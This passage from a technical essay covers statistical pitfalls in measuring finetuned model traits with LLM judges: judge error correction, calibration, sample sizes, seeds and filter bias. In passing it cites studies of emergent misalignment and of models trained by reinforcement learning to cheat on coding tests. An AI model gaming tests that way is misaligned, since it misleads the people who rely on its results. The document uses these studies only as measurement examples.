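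Much of the difficulty is in deciding which text to check. Vasileva's program removes the symbols for bold, italics and headings before it examines individual characters, because they could cause false failures. It checks only the text inside the answer markers, or the full response if a model leaves them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in 47% of its responses, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%, and 12 of the 15 models in at least 90%. For models that often omit the markers, some failures may come from reasoning or remarks that weren't meant to be part of the answer.

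The same thing could distort a count of capitals or Spanish. If a model's reasoning is in ordinary English and its answer is in capitalised Spanish, a program that reads the full output will find a mixture. It may report that neither trait is strong, although the answer the user sees is entirely in Spanish and in capitals.

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory instructions, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". No model's response to any of them passed every check. This is good evidence that the programs don't wrongly approve such responses, but it doesn't show that they never reject correct ones, because a program that rejected everything would give the same result. Finding false failures requires reading a sample of rejected responses or running the programs on responses known to be correct.

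### A test with known answers

A developer can test a judge on Spanish and capitals with very little hand labelling. For example, they can have 300 English replies in ordinary capitalisation translated into Spanish, then use a program to copy each English and Spanish reply into capitals. This gives four versions of every reply, and the developer knows the correct labels for all of them, apart from any mistakes in translation.

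Simple counts give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each trait. The design can also show whether one trait affects the score for the other. The Spanish reply and its capitalised copy have the same words, so their Spanish scores should be the same. If the capitalised copies score 20 points lower, the judge is underrating Spanish in capitals. That error could distort any comparison between a model that writes in capitals and one that doesn't.

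Dymkiewicz and colleagues already have most of the material for such a test in their 5,000 pairs of French answers with and without capitals. To select the pairs, they had GPT-5.6-luna score both versions for French and capitals, and required each version to average at least 70 for French. At least one judge can therefore recognise French in capitals.

That doesn't show whether scoring errors contributed to the surprisingly low French score of 27.5 for the model trained only on capitalised answers, because that score came from GPT-4.1-mini, not GPT-5.6-luna. The selection also removed any pair in which the capitalised version scored below 50 for French, so the remaining pairs can't show how often GPT-5.6-luna scores capitalised French too low. Running GPT-4.1-mini on both versions of all the pairs, including the rejected ones, would be a fairer test. Comparing GPT-5.6-luna's scores for capitals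 with the program's letter counts on the same answers would show how well it recognises capitals.

If a judge makes no mistakes on 300 replies of one kind, its true error rate on similar replies is probably below 1%. The test set should include lists of acronyms, code, quotations, mixed languages and scripts without letter case, with a separate result for each. Without separate results, a judge that fails on every quotation could still score 99% overall if quotations make up 1% of the test.

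The result applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. A newer model may not make the errors found in GPT-4o from August 2024, and it may make different ones. Peng and colleagues list the identifiers of the closed models they used and the dates on which they accessed them, mostly in April and May 2026. The dates matter because the company could change the model behind an identifier such as "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" without changing the name. A developer therefore has to repeat the test whenever the judge may have changed.

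## How judge errors distort a measured shift

A judge with a specificity of 0.97 labels 3% of non-Spanish replies as Spanish, so it will report a Spanish rate of about 3% for a model that never writes Spanish. A developer who knows how often the judge errs can correct the rate measured for one model. Correcting a shift between two models is harder, because the judge may err more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

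### From the observed rate to the true rate

A judge labels a reply as Spanish in two situations. Either the reply is in Spanish and the judge recognises it, or it isn't and the judge makes a mistake. If $r$ is the true trait rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the observed rate $p$ is on average

$$p = r \cdot Se + (1-r)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the correction:

$$r = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

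Suppose the judge labels 5% of replies as Spanish, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is then about (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.95 − 0.03), or 2.2%, which is about 22 out of 1,000 replies. The judge finds 21 of them and wrongly flags 29 others, so most of the replies it flags are false alarms, even though 97% of its labels are right.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and shows that a judge overstates the rate of a rare trait and understates the rate of a common one. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$, which is 37.5% for this judge. Unintended traits usually start near zero, so judge errors tend to inflate the measured rate before finetuning.

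The formula can also give an impossible rate, such as −1.1% if the same judge had flagged only 2% of replies. Lee and colleagues set any interval limit below 0 to 0 and any limit above 1 to 1. A slightly negative estimate is often due to chance, but a clearly negative one suggests that the judge's specificity on these replies is higher than the developer assumed.

### Equal and unequal errors

If the judge errs equally often on both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves

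$$\text{measured shift} = (Se + Sp - 1) \times \text{true shift}$$

The factor in brackets is called Youden's $J$, and it is 0.92 here. A true rise from 2% to 31% would appear as a rise from 4.8% to 31.5%, so the measured shift is 26.7 points instead of 29. The relative change is distorted much more, with the measured rate becoming 6.5 times as high when the true rate became 15.5 times as high. If the judge's error rates are the same before and after finetuning, they only shrink the shift and can't create one.

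A judge can produce a false shift if its error rates differ between the original and finetuned models. For example, if neither model ever writes in Spanish, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.99 on the original model's replies to 0.94 on the finetuned model's, the observed rate of Spanish replies rises from 1% to 6%.

A judge's specificity can change after finetuning even if the judge stays the same, because specificity is an average over whatever the model writes. For example, a judge might be right about 99.9% of plain English replies but only half of the English replies that quote a Spanish sentence. If finetuning raises the share of replies with such quotations from 2% to 12%, specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.94. Other properties of the text may matter too. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists verbosity and the answering model's family among the known influences on judges'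 preferences, and finetuning often changes the length of replies.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. The signed error in each model's rate is

$$b = (1-Sp)(1-r) - (1-Se)\,r$$

and the measured shift differs from the true one by $b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}$. A high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that this difference is small.

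Crayton's own experiment compares prompts, but the same arithmetic applies. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would accept. However, its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those rates come from few answers, and the differences were not statistically significant.

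Crayton gives better evidence from a larger comparison. It used 300 matched pairs of answers to test whether a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced more unsupported claims than a neutral one. The difference was 9.3 points with the automatic scorer. With the reference labels, it was 2.3 points, and the interval included zero. Another language model produced the reference labels, so this shows that the conclusion depends on the scorer, but not that the smaller figure is correct.

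### Calibrating the judge on each model

To correct a rate, a developer needs a *calibration set*, a set of replies with both a trusted label and the judge's label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that labelling only one model's replies and reusing the resulting sensitivity and specificity for the other model can cause serious errors.

Fiedler had two judges read the reasoning that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had written for multiple-choice questions, with the final answers removed. The judges decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option, and the answer key provided the true labels. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians over repeated resampling, so the differences shown don't exactly match those calculated from the columns.

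| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's calibration for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own calibration | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference, own calibration | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

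Gemma was the better model, but the uncorrected labels put it well behind, and the shared calibration made the error worse. The judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's sound reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Reusing one model's calibration for another shifts the corrected rate by

$$\frac{r\,\Delta Se - (1-r)\,\Delta Sp}{J_{\text{reused}}}$$

where $\Delta Se$ and $\Delta Sp$ are the sensitivity and specificity on the model being corrected minus those on the model that supplied the calibration. $J_{\text{reused}}$ is the value of $J$ on the supplying model. Here it was only 0.38, so the division multiplied the mismatch by about 2.6.

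A judge that detects Spanish should have a $J$ close to 1, so a developer needn't expect errors this large. Reusing the original model's calibration for the finetuned model is still a mistake when the trait is rare. In the example where specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.94, correcting both models with the original model's calibration increases the false shift from 5 points to 5.3. Using each model's own calibration reduces it to zero.

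Separate calibration removes the bias but can leave very little precision. With a judge this poor, Fiedler's interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. *Prediction-powered inference* did better. It starts from the average of the trusted labels and uses the judge only to adjust that average:

$$\hat r = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{cal}}$ is the trait rate among the labelled replies, and the two $p$ terms are the judge's rates on the test and calibration replies. The weight $\lambda$ approaches zero when the judge is uninformative, so the estimate then depends almost entirely on the trusted labels. In biology, the estimate had the right direction but overshot the true difference.

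Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A small difference isn't enough to justify sharing a calibration. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, but the shared calibration still produced a gap of −8.9 points when the true gap was +0.3. Sensitivity can rise while specificity falls by the same amount, which leaves $J$ unchanged. For a rare trait, comparing the two specificities directly is safer.

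### How many replies to label

The calibration set is a sample, so the corrected rate is uncertain even if the judge has scored a million replies. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of test replies, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled replies without and with the trait. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong label to each calibration group before calculating, and make similar small adjustments elsewhere, so that the interval also works for small samples.

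Suppose the 5% came from 1,000 test replies, and the developer had labelled 100 Spanish replies and 100 others. The estimate is 2.2%, but the interval runs from 0% to 5.5%. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. If the developer labelled 1,000 non-Spanish replies instead of 100 and found the same error rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.4% and 4.2%. It would then exclude zero, so the developer could conclude that the model writes some Spanish.

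The best division of labels therefore depends on how common the trait is. For an accurate judge, Lee and colleagues recommend roughly

$$m_0 = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}\; m_1$$

With the figures above, $m_0$ is about 15 times $m_1$, so 200 labels would cover 187 replies without the trait and 13 with it. The error rates aren't known in advance, so the procedure starts with a pilot of about ten replies of each kind.

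In simulations with a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, intervals that ignored judge error almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. This coverage depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on the calibration replies as on the test replies. The share of Spanish replies can differ between the two sets, so a developer may add more Spanish replies to the calibration set.

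Choosing replies because they are hard to judge changes the judge's measured error rates. In Crayton's study, 66.7% of the scorer's positive labels under the neutral prompt were correct in a sample enriched with difficult answers, compared with 95.8% in a balanced sample. Difficult replies are useful for finding a judge's mistakes, but the calibration set should be a random sample of each model's replies, with extra randomly chosen examples of whichever label is rare.

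A small calibration set can make a corrected estimate too imprecise to be useful. Crayton corrected another comparison using 48 labelled answers per prompt, and the resulting interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. Detecting a fall in the judge's specificity from 0.99 to 0.94 four times out of five would require roughly 200 replies from each model that had been labelled as lacking the trait.

When a trait is very rare, counting it directly in human-labelled replies can give a more precise estimate than using the same number of labelled replies to calibrate a judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, calibrating a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.97 is more precise only if the true rate is between 3.4% and 96.6%, even with unlimited test replies. So at a true rate of 2.2%, a direct count is more precise.

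When the causes of error are known, another option takes less work. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's errors separately for different kinds of reply, such as short and long ones. For Spanish, the groups could include plain English and English with quotations. A developer could then use the same error rates for each group across the models, weighting them by how often each model writes that kind of reply. This works only if the groups capture what makes the judge err. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists error rates that vary with the input as a problem for future work.

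### No Spanish in 100 replies

Even with a perfect judge, a trait that never appears in a sample may still occur at a low rate. If a model's true Spanish rate is $r$, the probability of seeing no Spanish in 100 independent replies is $(1-r)^{100}$. This probability is 5% when $r$ is 2.95%, so a count of zero gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of replies. Low judge sensitivity raises the bound. With 100 replies, it rises to 5.9% if the judge recognises only half of the Spanish ones.

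A simple bootstrap shows no uncertainty when the sample contains no Spanish. It draws replies at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the rate many times. Every draw then has a rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Tan and colleagues publish code for this kind of interval, and it returns zero width whenever all the values are equal.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes such an interval in a table, 0.0000 to 0.0000, for a model that gave 700 replies, none of them misaligned. If the replies were independent, the upper bound would be 0.4%. But they came from 83 groups, and if replies within a group always agreed, the bound would be 3.5%.

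Small counts also limit what a comparison can show. Suppose the original model answers none of 100 prompts in Spanish and the finetuned model answers five in Spanish. If the models were equally likely to switch, all five switches would come from the same model with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.3%. With six switches, the probability is 3.1%. A developer using the usual 5% threshold therefore needs at least six Spanish replies from the finetuned model to report a shift when the original model gives none.

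### More replies don't replace more seeds

More replies from one finetuned model give a better estimate of that model's trait rate. They don't show what another run of the same finetuning would produce. With $k$ seeds and $n$ replies per model, the variance of the average rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{k} + \frac{r(1-r)}{kn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the true rate between seeds. Suppose it is 10 points and the average rate is 30%. One model with 100 replies gives a standard error of 11.0 points. Collecting 10,000 replies from that model lowers it only to 10.0, but three models with 100 replies each bring it down to 6.4.

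Pooling the replies from all runs into one large sample hides the variation between runs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, use pooled replies for the error bars in their main chart, but they also test the run averages. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to cheat on coding tests, after first training some of the models on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them had scores from 0.25 to 0.36.

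Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways. The observed division is the most extreme, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. This is good evidence of a difference, and it doesn't depend on the number of replies.

With three seeds per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between two conditions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in a permutation test is 2/20, or 10%, however large the effect. Researchers with three seeds therefore have to assume something about how runs vary, usually that they follow a normal distribution. This gives a 95% interval of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. For the three Greek accuracy scores reported by Kirouane and Petrocheilos (76.2, 68.7 and 76.4), the interval is 62.9 to 84.7.

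Bootstrapping those three scores would give a 95% interval of 68.7 to 76.4, which is just their range. All three draws land on the lowest score with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the lower limit must be the lowest score, and by the same reasoning the upper limit must be the highest. The range of three runs contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time, not 95%. Dymkiewicz and colleagues resample both seeds and questions, which is better than resampling questions alone, but three seeds are still very few to resample.

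Three seeds are enough to support a very large effect that appears in every run, as the fall in the average capitals score from 90.5 to 9.1 with inoculation probably does. But three seeds can't rule out occasional failures. If a tenth of seeds produce a model with the trait, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will show it. Even when all three runs are clean, the same 95% bound as for replies allows up to 63% of seeds to produce the trait.

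### Replies that a filter removes

The correction formula applies only to replies that receive a score. Suppose 10 of 100 replies switch to Spanish, and a coherence filter rejects 8 of those 10 but none of the English replies. The reported rate is 2 of 92, or 2.2%, when the true rate is 10%. If $k_1$ and $k_0$ are the shares of replies with and without the trait that pass the filter, the reported rate is

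$$\frac{r\,k_1}{r\,k_1 + (1-r)\,k_0}$$

The filter doesn't bias the measured rate if $k_1$ and $k_0$ are equal, even if it removes half of the replies. If they differ, the rate converges to the wrong value, and collecting more replies won't correct it. Missing judge scores have the same effect if they are more common for one kind of reply, such as text in mixed languages.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues sensibly instruct their filter not to reject a reply for showing either trait. For their misalignment rates, they also recount the replies that pass the filter in every bootstrap draw. This accounts for chance variation in how many replies pass, but it can't show whether the filter favours one kind of reply.

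Counting the removed replies first as all lacking the trait and then as all having it gives lower and upper limits on the true rate. In the example, the true rate must be between 2% and 10%. In the condition where the filter rejected 287 of 600 replies, the limits would be 48 percentage points apart. For the two French conditions with 41 and 23 rejected replies, the exclusions could move the difference between their rates by up to 6.8 points in one direction or 3.8 in the other.

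For Spanish and capitals, the developer can run the rule-based check or language identification program on every reply before filtering, to measure the rate rather than only bounding it. Gibberish should stay in the denominator as its own category, so that a model can't appear to lose a trait just by producing more unreadable text.

### Is correction needed when a program can check the trait?

Correcting for judge errors is arguably unnecessary for traits such as capitalisation and reply language. A program can count capital letters exactly, and language identification is very reliable on a long reply in one language. With no errors, the correction leaves the observed rate unchanged. When error rates are close to zero, estimating them from a small calibration set only adds noise to an already accurate figure.

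Judge errors barely distort large shifts in clear-cut text. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99 on the original and finetuned models, a true shift of 29 percentage points is measured as 28.4. In such cases, a developer should use a labelling program, read a sample of its labels and report the uncorrected rate.

The objection doesn't hold for rates of a few percent, because a judge with a specificity of 0.99 wrongly flags 1% of the responses that lack the behaviour, and these false positives can account for much of the result. Programs also have a sensitivity and a specificity, and finetuning can change both, for example by making acronyms more common.

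Replies that mix languages are a more fundamental problem, because the measured shift depends on how they are counted. Suppose that after finetuning, 4% of replies are English answers with a Spanish translation added. A program that gives each reply a single label may report no shift, while a check for any Spanish sentence finds a shift of 4 percentage points. Both results are correct under their own definitions. The correction can only convert the judge's rate into the rate that the human labellers would have found, so the labellers need a rule for such replies before they start.

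Giving mixed replies their own category is often the best solution. The correction still applies, but more categories require more labelled replies. The developer records how often the judge gives each label to replies in each true category, arranges these shares in a matrix $M$, and calculates the true shares as $M^{-1}p$, where $p$ now lists the observed share of each label.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-category scale. It put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that actually contained 250. Correcting the estimate with 200 labelled items brought it to 265, but made its standard error over ten repetitions about five times as large.

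Some replies have no correct language label. "Madrid", for example, is the right answer to a question about Spain's capital in either language. Forcing a label on such replies would add errors that no calibration could measure, so these replies should count as undetermined and stay in the denominator.
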